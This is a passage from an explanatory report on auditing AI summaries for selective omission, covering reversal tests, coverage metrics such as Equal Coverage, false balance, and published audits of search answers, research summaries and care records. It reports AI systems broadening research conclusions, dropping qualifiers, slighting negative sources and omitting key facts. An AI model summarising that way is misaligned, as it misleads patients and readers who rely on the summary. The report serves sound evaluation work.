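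The coverage gap can't isolate direction in this way because it compares different facts. Summary A might have left out the heart attacks because they came at the end of the paper, and statistical tests on existing summaries have the same problem. The reversal test avoids this by comparing each finding with its own opposite in the same place. Position does matter. In an experiment on 15 systems, *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a false answer planted in a passage was most likely to replace a model's correct one when it came near the end.

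Suppose an auditor tests 200 pairs, each based on a different finding:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| System reports both versions or neither | 136 |
| System reports only the favourable version | 46 |
| System reports only the unfavourable version | 18 |

The 136 pairs with the same result both times provide no evidence of a preference. If direction didn't matter, the other 64 should split about evenly, 32 to 32. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

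(46 − 18)² / (46 + 18) = 28² / 64 = 12.25

The system reported favourable versions 14 percentage points more often than unfavourable ones (28 of 200), with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 22 points. An imbalance this large would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 tests (p ≈ 0.0005). This is evidence about the system's general tendency, but it doesn't show why any particular summary left something out.

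Null results are hard to reverse fairly. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), which pairs 6,962 trial findings with versions that claim the opposite effect, notes that a null result has no clean opposite. Study 4's finding of no fewer migraine days (I6) is one example. If a system reports this finding only after the auditor changes it to "fewer migraine days", the system may be more likely to report findings of an effect than null results, whichever claim they support. The auditor could check this by also testing a version that says "more migraine days".

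Reversing an important finding may change the summary's main claim, and therefore which findings are inconvenient for that claim. The auditor should classify findings as inconvenient or not based on the claim chosen at the start, and report how often the summary's claim changed.

### The closest published experiments

No published experiment seems to have reversed findings in source texts and measured whether AI summaries still report them. The closest is *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023), which replaced one politician's name with another's in the same news article and compared the summaries. It found substantial differences across four summarisation models, especially for articles that focused heavily on the original politician. This shows that a small edit can reveal unequal treatment, but a name isn't evidence for or against a claim, and the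 models are now old.

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) uses two sets of laboratory reports that are identical except that selected results are reversed. The full record in one set favours a particular answer on biological grounds, and the other does not. However, the task is to solve a puzzle about the reports, not to summarise them.

An auditor could reuse materials from other studies. The 6,962 trial findings are already paired with opposites, and *MedMeta* (2026) includes a prompt for rewriting a medical conclusion as its opposite while keeping the study design and making the result plausible.

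### Practical limits

A system might leave out a finding because the edited document looks implausible. Careful editing makes this less likely. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), human reviewers judged 92 of 100 edited evidence texts plausible and free of visible signs of editing. But small oversights can distort the results. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. These mismatches roughly doubled the share of claims that seemed to come from memory.

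Models differ in how readily they notice such edits. In about a quarter of its records, the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested, with 14 billion parameters, gave both the changed value and the true one and objected to the source. The smaller models almost never did this. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in real trial reports with made-up words, household objects or poisons, but nine models still drew much the same conclusions as from the originals. A prompt encouraging scepticism raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Implausible edits may therefore matter less than expected, but newer models could be more likely to flag them.

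A model may also remember the true finding. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 passages edited to contain false answers to trivia questions. When it had already answered a question correctly without sources, it adopted the false answer only about 8% of the time if the prompt let it use its own knowledge, and about 20% if the prompt told it to trust the documents. In *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026), a model kept proposing real ecological patterns after the researchers had reversed them in the data. An auditor should therefore use recent or obscure findings, and first ask the system about them without any sources. It also helps to start half the pairs from favourable findings and make those unfavourable, so that the edited version is not always the favourable one.

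Live search systems are the hardest to test because an outsider can't easily replace the pages they retrieve. Zhou and colleagues disabled live search and gave every system fixed passages. An auditor can also upload the edited documents, but this doesn't test whether the system would have found them. Supplying sources can also change the answer. Publishing the edited pages online would expose patients to false medical results. The company that runs the system could avoid these problems by substituting the pages after the search and before the model reads them.

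## When does omission amount to bias?

An auditor who can't edit a system's sources has to judge it by the summaries it has already written. The simplest measure is the coverage gap between favourable and inconvenient facts, which is 0.54 for summary A in the migraine example and −0.08 for summary B. Because the gap compares the share of each kind of fact that a summary includes, not the number, a mostly favourable summary can have no gap if the evidence is also mostly favourable.

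### Testing a single summary

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. There are 167,960 ways to pick nine of the 20 migraine facts. In 3,960 of them, the nine include exactly one inconvenient fact, as in summary A, and in 220 they include none. Another 540 are at least as lopsided in the other direction. The two-sided p-value for summary A is therefore 4,720/167,960, or about 0.028. For summary B it is 1, because four inconvenient facts out of nine is the most likely result of picking at random.

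A p-value of 0.028 looks like fairly good evidence against summary A, but it depends on decisions that another auditor might dispute. If the auditor excludes the missing comparison group in study 3 (I5) as unimportant, p rises to 0.057. If the auditor keeps it but splits the rise in blood pressure (I4) into two facts, p is 0.08.

The test also assumes that the system chose each fact independently, but a writer who reports one result from a trial is likely to report the next one too. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) found similar clustering in what people highlight on web pages, where 55% of popular highlighted sentences were next to another one, compared with 25% if their placement had been random. If the independent units in the migraine example are the studies and not the facts, there are only four. Summary A has a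 positive gap in all four, but four tossed coins all land the same way up one time in eight.

An auditor who tests 100 fair summaries should expect a few to have low p-values by chance, so good evidence of bias has to come from a pattern across many summaries.

### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one fairness measure for single summaries and another for whole collections. It focused on documents that take different sides, such as positive and negative reviews of the same product.

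Earlier researchers had mostly used proportional representation, which requires each side's share of the summary to match its share of the documents. This works badly when documents repeat each other. If two-thirds of the reviews are positive but mostly make the same two points, the summary has to repeat itself to give them two-thirds of its space. Li and colleagues instead count a document as covered if it supports a claim in the summary, so one sentence can cover many similar reviews. They calculate this as follows:

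1. A language model splits the summary into simple claims.
2. An entailment model estimates the probability that each chunk of a document, about 100 words long, entails each claim. The document's score for a claim is the highest probability among its chunks.
3. The document's coverage, p(d), is its average score over all the claims.

Equal Coverage compares the groups of documents within one summary:

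EC = (1/K) × Σ |p(all) − p(k)|

K is the number of groups, p(k) is the average coverage of documents in group k, and p(all) is the average for all documents. Zero means perfectly even coverage.

Because Equal Coverage ignores the direction of an imbalance, a system that always favours negative reviews can get the same average score as one that favours each side half the time. Coverage Parity separates them by averaging over the whole collection before taking absolute values:

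CP = (1/K) × Σ |average of (p(d) − p(all)) over all documents in group k|

Imbalances in opposite directions now cancel out, so what remains is a consistent lean.

Li and colleagues tested 13 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on reviews, tweets and news articles. Most models over-represented negative product reviews. All over-represented left-leaning tweets, while most over-represented right-leaning news articles. These imbalances were small, with most Coverage Parity scores below 0.03.

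On product reviews, almost all the models also favoured whichever opinion was more common among the documents. An auditor needs to allow for this, because if most questions in an audit have mostly favourable evidence, a system that follows the majority will look biased towards good news. To address this, Li and colleagues included equal numbers of document sets dominated by each side.

They also asked people to judge 25 summaries on which Equal Coverage and proportional representation disagreed. The judgments were closer to Equal Coverage in 17 cases, though agreement between the raters was only moderate. Coverage Parity scores can also depend on which entailment model is used. On one set of tweets, scores from the main model had almost no correlation with scores from two others, although the models agreed well on most of the other data.

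Developers can also train models to do better on these measures. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) describes a method called FairPO. A model writes three summaries: one from all the documents, one with some documents removed from the side it over-represented in the first, and one with some removed from the side it under-represented. It then learns to prefer the summary with the best Equal Coverage score to the one with the worst. Training gives more weight to examples that offset the model's overall lean.

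Across three small models, FairPO reduced average Equal Coverage from about 0.051 to 0.040–0.045, and Coverage Parity from 0.013–0.016 to about 0.005. Human raters judged its summaries fairer than those from a standard training method in 18 of 30 pairs, and less fair in 9.

### Neglected sources and neglected findings

Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity measure how far a source supports the summary's claims. They don't measure how much of the source the summary reports, so a source can score well even if the summary omits everything in it that counts against the main claim.

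Suppose an auditor classes migraine studies 1 and 3 as supporting the drug and studies 2 and 4 as casting doubt on it. Now take summary B and replace each inconvenient claim with a favourable one from the same study. The results from study 2 about week 24 (I2) and patients quitting (I3) give way to missed workdays (F6) and quality of life (F7). The results from study 4 about migraine days (I6) and heart attacks (I7) give way to shorter attacks (F11) and less nausea (F12). If each claim is supported only by its own study, the scores are:

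| | Summary A | Summary B | Summary B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from studies 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 3, 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 2, 2 |
| Inconvenient facts reported | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Equal Coverage (0 is even) | 0.083 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Coverage gap | 0.54 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

The rewritten summary contains only good news, but its Equal Coverage score is as good as summary B's and better than summary A's. Coverage Parity uses the same document scores, so it has the same weakness.

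Equal Coverage is better at detecting a neglected source. If summary B had contained two more claims from study 1 instead of its two from study 4, its score would have worsened from 0.028 to 0.083. The metric suits the material that Li and colleagues mostly used. A 40-word product review or a tweet usually expresses one opinion, so a summary that neglects an opinion also neglects the documents that express it. A trial report, however, often contains evidence on both sides.

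*Answer Bubbles* applied both measures to AI search. Its procedure measures coverage as the fraction of a summary's claims that a source entails, though one caption describes the reverse, the fraction of source content that the summary's claims entail. The average coverage of 0.50 for GPT with web search therefore means roughly that a typical cited source supported half of the summary's claims. A summary could reach that score while using very little of each source.

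The human raters in Li and colleagues' test of FairPO applied something closer to the coverage gap. Li and colleagues asked them to work out what share of the distinct positive opinions, and what share of the distinct negative ones, each summary mentioned. A summary that mentioned 80% of the negative opinions and 50% of the positive ones counted as leaning negative. An auditor can do the same with facts, whichever source they come from.

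### Other explanations for a gap

A gap that persists across many summaries may still have little to do with whether the facts are good or bad news. Inconvenient facts may differ from favourable ones in other ways that affect what a system reports:

- **Position.** Papers often discuss their limitations near the end. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries were slightly more similar to the beginning of a source than to the rest. In long legal cases, *ARC* (2025) found that models drew more on the beginning and end than on the middle. The order of the documents can matter too, according to research reviewed in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025).
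- **Length.** A long source has more to report, and the measure can exaggerate its advantage. Equal Coverage uses each document's best-matching chunk, so a longer document has more chances of a match. In *Answer Bubbles*, short sources seemed to be under-represented by about 15 percentage points in one system. When the researchers averaged the chunks instead, the difference became 2 points in the other direction.
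- **Repetition.** Two migraine studies found fewer migraine or headache days on the drug, but only one reported heart attacks. Repetition within a source can also affect retrieval. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that search models favoured passages that repeated a name from the query.
- **Hedged wording.** A firm statement may be easier to extract than a cautious one, and *Answer Bubbles* found that sources with words like "always" and "definitely" received more coverage.
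- **Relevance.** Some inconvenient facts may simply matter less to the question.

An auditor can deal with these differences by matching, which means comparing each inconvenient fact only with favourable facts that are similar in other respects. Nakayashiki and Watanabe used matching to test whether AI tools that shorten documents keep the sentences that readers highlight. Highlighted sentences tend to be long and near the start, so a program that kept only the beginning of each document seemed to favour them by about 10 percentage points, even though it ignored their content. When the researchers compared them with sentences of similar length and position in the same document, this difference almost disappeared. A language model still kept 38.4% of the highlighted sentences and 19.9% of the matched ones.

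Another test of the method used artificial selections that depended only on position and length. When the analysis controlled for position alone, 20% to 36% of these tests wrongly showed a preference for highlighted sentences. Matching on both position and length reduced this to between 4.5% and 7%, but 38% of the highlighted sentences had no suitable match and were lost from the comparison. An auditor with only 20 migraine facts would have very few left to compare.

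In *Selective citation in scientific literature*, Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019) examined 169 publications on whether bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, harms human health. These publications could have made 12,432 citations to one another and made 808. A regression covering all the possible citations estimated how each feature of a publication affected its odds of being cited. Publications with statistically significant results had 1.57 times the odds of being cited, or 1.48 times after adjusting for study design, so differences in design explained little of the preference.

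For AI summaries, the auditor can treat each fact that a summary could have reported as one row of data:

log odds of being reported = a + b × inconvenient + c × position + d × length + e × repetition + f × hedging + g × relevance

"Inconvenient" is 1 for an inconvenient fact and 0 for a favourable one. If b is negative, the system reports inconvenient facts less often than similar favourable ones. Rows from the same summary aren't independent, so the model also needs a term for each summary, and ideally one for each source. Urlings and colleagues grouped citations by the citing publication for this reason, and *Determinants of Citation in Epidemiological Studies on Phthalates* did the same.

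### What to adjust for

Urlings and colleagues place reasons for choosing a citation on a scale from justified, such as a study's quality, to unjustified, such as its result. The same distinction helps an auditor interpret an omission. A summary can justifiably leave out a fact because it has little relevance, but not because it appears late in a paper.

Suppose a system omits the heart attacks in study 4 because they come at the end of the report. Adjusting for position might make the gap disappear, which would help the developer find the cause. But readers still wouldn't learn about the heart attacks, and the system would still omit relevant evidence more often when it was inconvenient. The auditor should therefore report the gap after adjusting only for relevance, then a second figure that adjusts for everything else. The first shows what readers are missing, and the second gives some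 idea of whether the system responds to the direction of the evidence.

Even the second figure may reflect an unmeasured factor. Nakayashiki and Watanabe calculated that one difference remaining after matching, in how often sentences used the document's main terms, could account for up to 37% of their result. If the auditor can edit the sources, the reversal test is a stronger check on direction.

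### The problem of false balance

The coverage gap gives all facts equal weight, but some evidence is much stronger than the rest. False balance means presenting two sides as if they had similar support when they don't. Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, argues that this misleads even sensible readers. People who can't assess the evidence themselves may reasonably take a balanced report as a sign that experts are divided.

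False balance can involve omission. Terzian describes a study of how the BBC covered a claim, made during the 2019 British election campaign, that the government was building 40 new hospitals. The BBC's fact-checkers had found that it wasn't, but its television news just presented the prime minister's claim alongside the opposition leader's rebuttal, without saying which the evidence supported.

Telling people how expert opinion is divided may not fully correct the impression left by presenting one comment from each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed participants how many experts on a panel took each view of an issue. Some participants also read one comment from each side and knew how the comments had been selected. They perceived less agreement among the experts than participants who saw only the numbers,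 and distinguished less clearly between issues with strong and weak consensus.

The coverage gap detects the crudest form of false balance. If 38 facts favour a claim and two count against it, a summary that reports two of each has a gap of −0.95. But counting facts doesn't account for the quality of the evidence. Ten small, poorly run trials might contribute 30 facts in favour of a claim, while one large, careful trial contributes three against it. A summary that reported a third of each would have a gap of zero while giving most of its space to the weaker evidence.

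*A dangerous balancing act*, an article on science reporting, quotes the advice that balanced coverage means "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a fixed quota for RAG systems of two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, regardless of their strength. The quota is meant for controversial questions without a widely accepted answer, where it corrected much of the slant caused by one-sided documents. On a settled scientific question, it could suggest a controversy that doesn't exist, which is the main argument for weighting sources by evidence.

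Experiments suggest that a summary should explain how strong the evidence is, as well as report more of the stronger side. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people mock television debates about a vaccine for a fictitious disease. Warning viewers about false balance beforehand reduced the influence of the vaccine's opponents, but having five advocates and one opponent instead of three of each did not measurably reduce it. Northwestern University (2022) reports that emphasising the expert consensus on climate change reduced the weight readers gave to people who denied it. A summary of the migraine evidence might therefore help readers more by identifying study 4 as the largest trial than by adding another of its results.

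Current models may not be especially prone to false balance on settled science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found almost none in three models, even when users expressed scepticism. One of them, Llama, asserted the consensus more often in response. This is somewhat reassuring for topics with a clear consensus, but a disputed drug is a harder case.

### Who chooses the weights

The main objection to weighting is that someone has to decide which evidence is stronger, and an auditor who already doubts the drug may find reasons to rate study 4 highly. Journalists adopted balance partly to avoid this problem. Schmid and colleagues describe balance as a way to keep reporters' own interpretations out of the news, and Terzian notes that reporters often lack the time or expertise to check competing claims. The same may be true of an auditor testing hundreds of summaries on unfamiliar subjects.

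Research on summarising opinions doesn't offer a single standard. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) considers representing groups equally or in proportion to their size, and argues that different uses need different rules. *REFER* (2025) follows the proportional approach by having a model count how many reviews express each opinion before it writes. Proportional representation makes sense for hotel reviews, where each guest's experience matters about equally, but the number of papers on each side is a poor guide to whether a drug works.

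*Fairness for Whom?* (2021) points out that earlier work tried to be fair to the people who wrote the source texts and ignored the people who read the summaries. For selective omission, readers matter more, because a patient needs to know about a serious risk, while the researchers behind a weak trial have no particular right to be included in the summary.

An auditor can limit the influence of personal judgment by choosing several plausible sets of weights before reading the summaries, then checking whether the result depends on them. In the migraine example, one auditor might exclude study 4 as unreliable, while another might give each of its facts three times the usual weight because it was the largest trial:

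| Weight of each fact from study 4 | Coverage gap, summary A | Coverage gap, summary B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (excluded) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 (same as other studies) | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.55 | −0.26 |

Summary B leans slightly towards the drug or clearly against it depending on how much the auditor trusts study 4, so any accusation of bias would rest on that judgment. Summary A has a gap of at least 0.50 in every case. Even someone who thinks study 4 is worthless can object that summary A doesn't mention that the first trial excluded people with heart disease, or that the benefit in the second trial had disappeared by week 24.

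## What have audits of AI summaries found?

Researchers have audited AI summaries of scientific papers, web pages, news, care records and medical consultations, but few set out to measure selective omission. Some counted omissions without checking which side they helped, and others compared how much the summaries drew on different kinds of source. The clearest evidence of bias in one direction comes from research on lost qualifiers.

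### Qualifiers lost from summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee tested models on 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical journals. They also tested some of the models on 100 full medical articles. They called a conclusion generalised if it used the present tense, referred to a whole category or recommended an action, and restricted if it did none of these.

For the six newer models they used only the medical abstracts, of which 80 had restricted conclusions and 20 had generalised ones. A model could therefore broaden 80 conclusions and narrow 20. Dividing the paper's counts by these totals shows how far each model leaned when the researchers simply asked for a summary:

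| Model | Restricted conclusions it broadened | Generalised conclusions it narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

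Rates are a better test of bias than raw counts, which would make every model look biased. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 conclusions and narrowed three, but it could have broadened four times as many conclusions as it could have narrowed, so the two rates were almost the same. LLaMA and ChatGPT-4o clearly leaned towards broader conclusions. The evidence is weaker for the models in between, because 20 abstracts are too few to measure narrowing precisely.

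Dropping a qualifier nearly always makes a claim seem stronger, so these omissions bias summaries in one direction, at least for LLaMA and ChatGPT-4o. LLaMA, for example, called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people. The original conclusion was that the drug beat placebo over 26 weeks and had no effect on body mass index, but LLaMA's sentence omitted both the time limit and the null result.

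This doesn't mean that the models are biased toward positive findings. ChatGPT-3.5 also broadened a null result, turning a trial's finding that coffee drinkers had no significant increase in a type of extra heartbeat into a general statement about coffee. Broadened conclusions also aren't always misleading. Peters and Chin-Yee counted changing "was associated" to "is associated" as broadening, and they didn't judge whether the evidence justified the wider wording.

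The comparison between models and people used medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for other experts. The AI summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion that the experts' summaries had (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect. Expert summaries are a demanding standard, and the models might have compared better with university press releases.

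Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by 90%. With this prompt, DeepSeek broadened 67 of the 80 restricted conclusions, up from 29, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 8, down from 14. A prompt to work step by step had no significant effect overall. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds by 76%, but many chatbots don't let users change it.

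The closest evidence on newer systems is Gumus's October 2026 test, in which medical search agents still often overstated the certainty of the evidence. This suggests that the tendency persists, but the evidence is indirect because Gumus graded certainty, not breadth.

### How search answers use the sources they cite

The March 2026 audit *Answer Bubbles* used 11,000 queries that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. The researchers ran them through GPT-4o-mini with and without web search, Google's AI Overviews and ordinary Google Search. They measured source use in AI Overviews and GPT with search, using 1,100 queries for each. For this they adapted Coverage Parity, which detects whether one kind of source consistently supports less of a summary than others.

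In AI Overviews, sources with a negative tone supported 13.8 percentage points less of the answer than the average source cited alongside them, while positive sources supported 1.1 points more. Social media and forum pages had the largest shortfall of any category, at 22.1 points, even though AI Overviews cited them fairly often. For GPT with search, the shortfall for negative sources was 3.7 points and was not statistically significant.

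AI Overviews therefore used their sources unevenly, and in a consistent direction. But a source's tone doesn't show whether its evidence supports the answer. An angry forum post about years of untreated migraine is negative but supports the case for the drug, while the journal article reporting the heart attacks in study 4 would probably be neutral in tone. The audit didn't sort sources by whether they supported each answer's main claim, so it shows that AI Overviews treated sources differently by tone, but not that they selectively omitted evidence.

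The size of the lean is also uncertain. Nobody checked the entailment scores by hand, and the researchers could not retrieve every cited page. They also measured each feature of a source separately, so some of the 13.8 points could reflect length or type of site. Forum posts may be both shorter and more negative than other pages, and short sources had a shortfall of 17.7 points in AI Overviews, partly because of how the metric treats length. It may also be reasonable for a summary to draw less on an anonymous forum post than on an encyclopedia.

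The queries date from around 2018 and GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the results may not hold for current systems or for disputed questions. AI Overviews also appeared for only 57.8% of the queries, and least often for technology, travel and sports.

The same audit also found fewer qualifiers in search answers. Tentative words such as "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% of AI Overviews. Words expressing certainty fell less sharply. The researchers suggest that search answers sound more confident than their sources warrant, but they compared the answers with each other, not with the sources. A model answering from memory may also have better reason to hedge, so this result alone doesn't show omission or a lean.

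### Unsupported claims in Google AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues collected AI Overviews on a much larger scale, running 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. These searches produced 7,583 overviews, from which they checked 98,020 claims against the cited pages. Of these claims, 11.0% were inconsistent with the cited pages, including 7.0% that were "omitted", meaning that no cited page addressed them.

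The true rate may be lower because the researchers did not retrieve social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather queries also caused false alarms, because forecasts had changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. The checking seems reliable, since human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

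This audit checked only the claims in the overviews, so it does not show whether the overviews omitted evidence or leaned to one side, even for the 41.9% whose claims all passed.

The remaining inconsistent claims are more relevant because the system cited a page that counted against its own claim. A cited page contradicted 2.7% of all claims, and for another 1.4% the cited pages contradicted each other. For example, one overview gave 2024 as the release year of the film *Good Grief*, although one of its sources listed 2023. An auditor could search these roughly 4,000 claims for selective omission by checking how many matter and whether the overview mentioned the disagreement elsewhere.

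The tool that split the overviews into claims missed at least one fact in 62 of 100 sampled overviews, so it would need improvement before anyone used it to measure coverage. If it failed to extract the heart attacks from summary B, an auditor would wrongly record them as omitted. If it failed to extract them from study 4, they would be missing from the reference fact list, and summary A would not be penalized for leaving them out.

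### Missing context in answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, looked for missing information in their audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers, partly on whether each gave a non-expert enough facts and viewpoints to understand the subject without being misled.

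Significant problems with context appeared in 14% of answers, less often than significant problems with sourcing (31%) or accuracy (20%). Copilot had the highest rate of context problems, at 23%, while the other three assistants were each around 10%. Sweden's SVT thought Copilot's short answers were probably to blame.

In one of the journalists' examples, Copilot was asked what China exports and cited an article about a radio debate, but reported only one of the two opposing views. In another, ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to its source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. Without that qualifier, readers would think climate change had intensified 11% of the 219 events, rather than 86% of those studied.

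Other omissions made things sound worse. Perplexity's answer included an estimate that the Myanmar earthquake might have killed between 10,000 and 100,000 people. It described the figures as unconfirmed but omitted that they were a forecast made just after the earthquake. Copilot's answer described the spread of bird flu among mammals as worrying without explaining whether people could catch it.

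This is good evidence that assistants leave out things that matter, because journalists read the answers and judged the consequences for a reader. It doesn't show that the omissions leaned one way. The EBU published the rate of context problems but not how many omissions favoured each side, and its examples favour different sides. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) separates missing facts from missing viewpoints, which would help a future audit. But it also counts irrelevant information as a context problem, so some of the 14% may not be omissions.

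The prompts included a request to use the participating broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists knew that reporting, which helped them judge the answers, but most people don't ask for news this way. Broadcasters also have a stake in the results because they are pressing AI companies for more control over their content. The answers date from May and June 2025, and the assistants had already been improving. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the BBC's two rounds of testing.

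### Research agents and clinical notes

Tests of research agents have also found omissions, but they reveal little about whether those omissions favour a report's main claim. Yu, Tang and colleagues counted overlooked contradictions, which are likely to be inconvenient for the claim, together with overreliance on particular sources, which may not favour it. Their counts therefore can't establish a bias towards the claim.

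The agents in Gumus's study sometimes failed to report a review's harm result correctly. If they were hiding bad news, they should have omitted harms more often than comparable benefits. But the study graded harms and benefits by different criteria, so its results show omission without clear evidence that the agents favored benefits.

Audits of clinical notes have similarly confirmed omissions. Fox and colleagues' study of AI scribes and the clinician review in *OmitEHR* both judged how important the missing facts were or whether they belonged in the summary, but neither compared how often reassuring and worrying facts were left out. A missing normal blood test and a missing drug allergy both count as omissions, but only the missing allergy makes the patient look safer to treat.

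### Different summaries for men and women

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) came closer to isolating bias because it changed only the gender of the person described in the source text. Rickman took descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London council's records, made a male and a female version of each, had four models summarise both at six different lengths, and compared the 29,616 summaries. Both versions described identical needs, so differences in need couldn't explain any difference between their summaries.

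Llama 3 showed no significant differences between its summaries about men and women. Google's Gemma emphasised physical and mental health more in its summaries about men, and described men's conditions more directly. Council staff allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary plays down her health problems might receive less help than a man in the same situation.

This is a slant in emphasis that probably involves some omission, but Rickman mainly counted words. A lower count of health terms could mean that Gemma left out a condition or that it used vaguer language. The study also tested whether the person's gender affected the summary, but did not test whether a fact counted against the summary's main claim. If a summary mainly claimed that a woman was coping well at home, for example, her missing health problems would be evidence against that claim. To show selective omission,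 an auditor would have to identify the main claim and check which facts were missing.

Both models date from 2024 and are small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the contrast between them shows that findings about one model may not apply to another. Rickman also tested the measuring tools before using them. Rickman dropped one sentiment-scoring program because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records, and this bias could have looked like bias in the summaries.

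### Effects on readers

In September 2026, Sim, Eiger and Kohno reported in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* that they had asked language models to summarise short clips in which a car hits a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), each clip was a simple animation with the collision as its only real event, and the researchers asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision.

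The systems omitted the most important fact in the source, but this doesn't show a preference for harmless events. Both clips contained the same central event, and the systems may have failed to recognise it. To detect such a preference, the researchers would also need clips in which the main event was good news, such as a driver stopping just in time. Failures at interpreting video may also have little to do with how models summarise text.

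In the second part of the study, people watched the accident and then read either an accurate AI summary or a misleading one. Their memories were 84% accurate after the accurate summary and 45% accurate after the misleading one, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Khusainov (2026), in the Russian site Medical Insider, adds that the effect occurred whether readers thought a person or an AI had written the summary. Labelling a summary as AI-generated may therefore offer little protection.

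SmarterArticles describes the misleading summaries as getting a detail wrong, so the experiment seems to have tested false information rather than omission. It therefore may not show that leaving out the collision makes people forget it. An omission might have a weaker effect, or none, on someone who watched the accident, because it doesn't give them a false detail to remember in place of what they saw. But people who read a summary of medical trials usually haven't seen the evidence, so they have no memory of their own to compare with the summary.

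Other evidence on readers is also indirect. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. Broockman and Kalla's experiment with Fox News viewers can't separate the effect of omission from that of a change in tone. A direct test would give some people summary A and others summary B, then ask how safe they thought the migraine drug was and whether they would take it.

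Readers are unlikely to discover an omission themselves. *Answer Bubbles* cites a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only 1% of visits. Journalists in the EBU audit could spend several hours thoroughly checking a single answer. Many readers may also see no reason to check. In a BBC survey cited in the EBU report, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

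## How can these methods be combined in one audit?

A faithfulness check can't find a missing study, and a coverage score doesn't show which side the missing facts favour. A full audit therefore needs several methods. Their order matters because people who have seen a summary, or know which system wrote it, may adjust their standards to fit. This order guards against that:

1. Choose the questions, build the source pool and write down how the analysis will work. An auditor who does this after seeing the answers can pick whatever makes a system look bad, or good.
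2. List the relevant facts in the sources before reading any summary. Otherwise the list tends to follow what the summaries mention, and facts that all of them omit never get onto it.
3. Have people label each fact's direction and importance without knowing which systems are under test. This keeps their opinion of a company from deciding what counts as inconvenient.
4. Check whether each summary reports each fact, one fact at a time. Judges that answer a general question about what is missing overlook most omissions.
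5. Test the gap between coverage of favourable and inconvenient facts, allowing for facts that come from the same summary. A few lopsided summaries could otherwise pass for a pattern.
6. Have people review a random sample of the summaries that the automated check flagged, and another of those it passed. Reviewing only the flags would never reveal what the check missed.

### Preparing the questions and the facts

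*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also advises deciding in advance what to measure. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies. The guide covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave, such as omission audits, but this advice applies to both.

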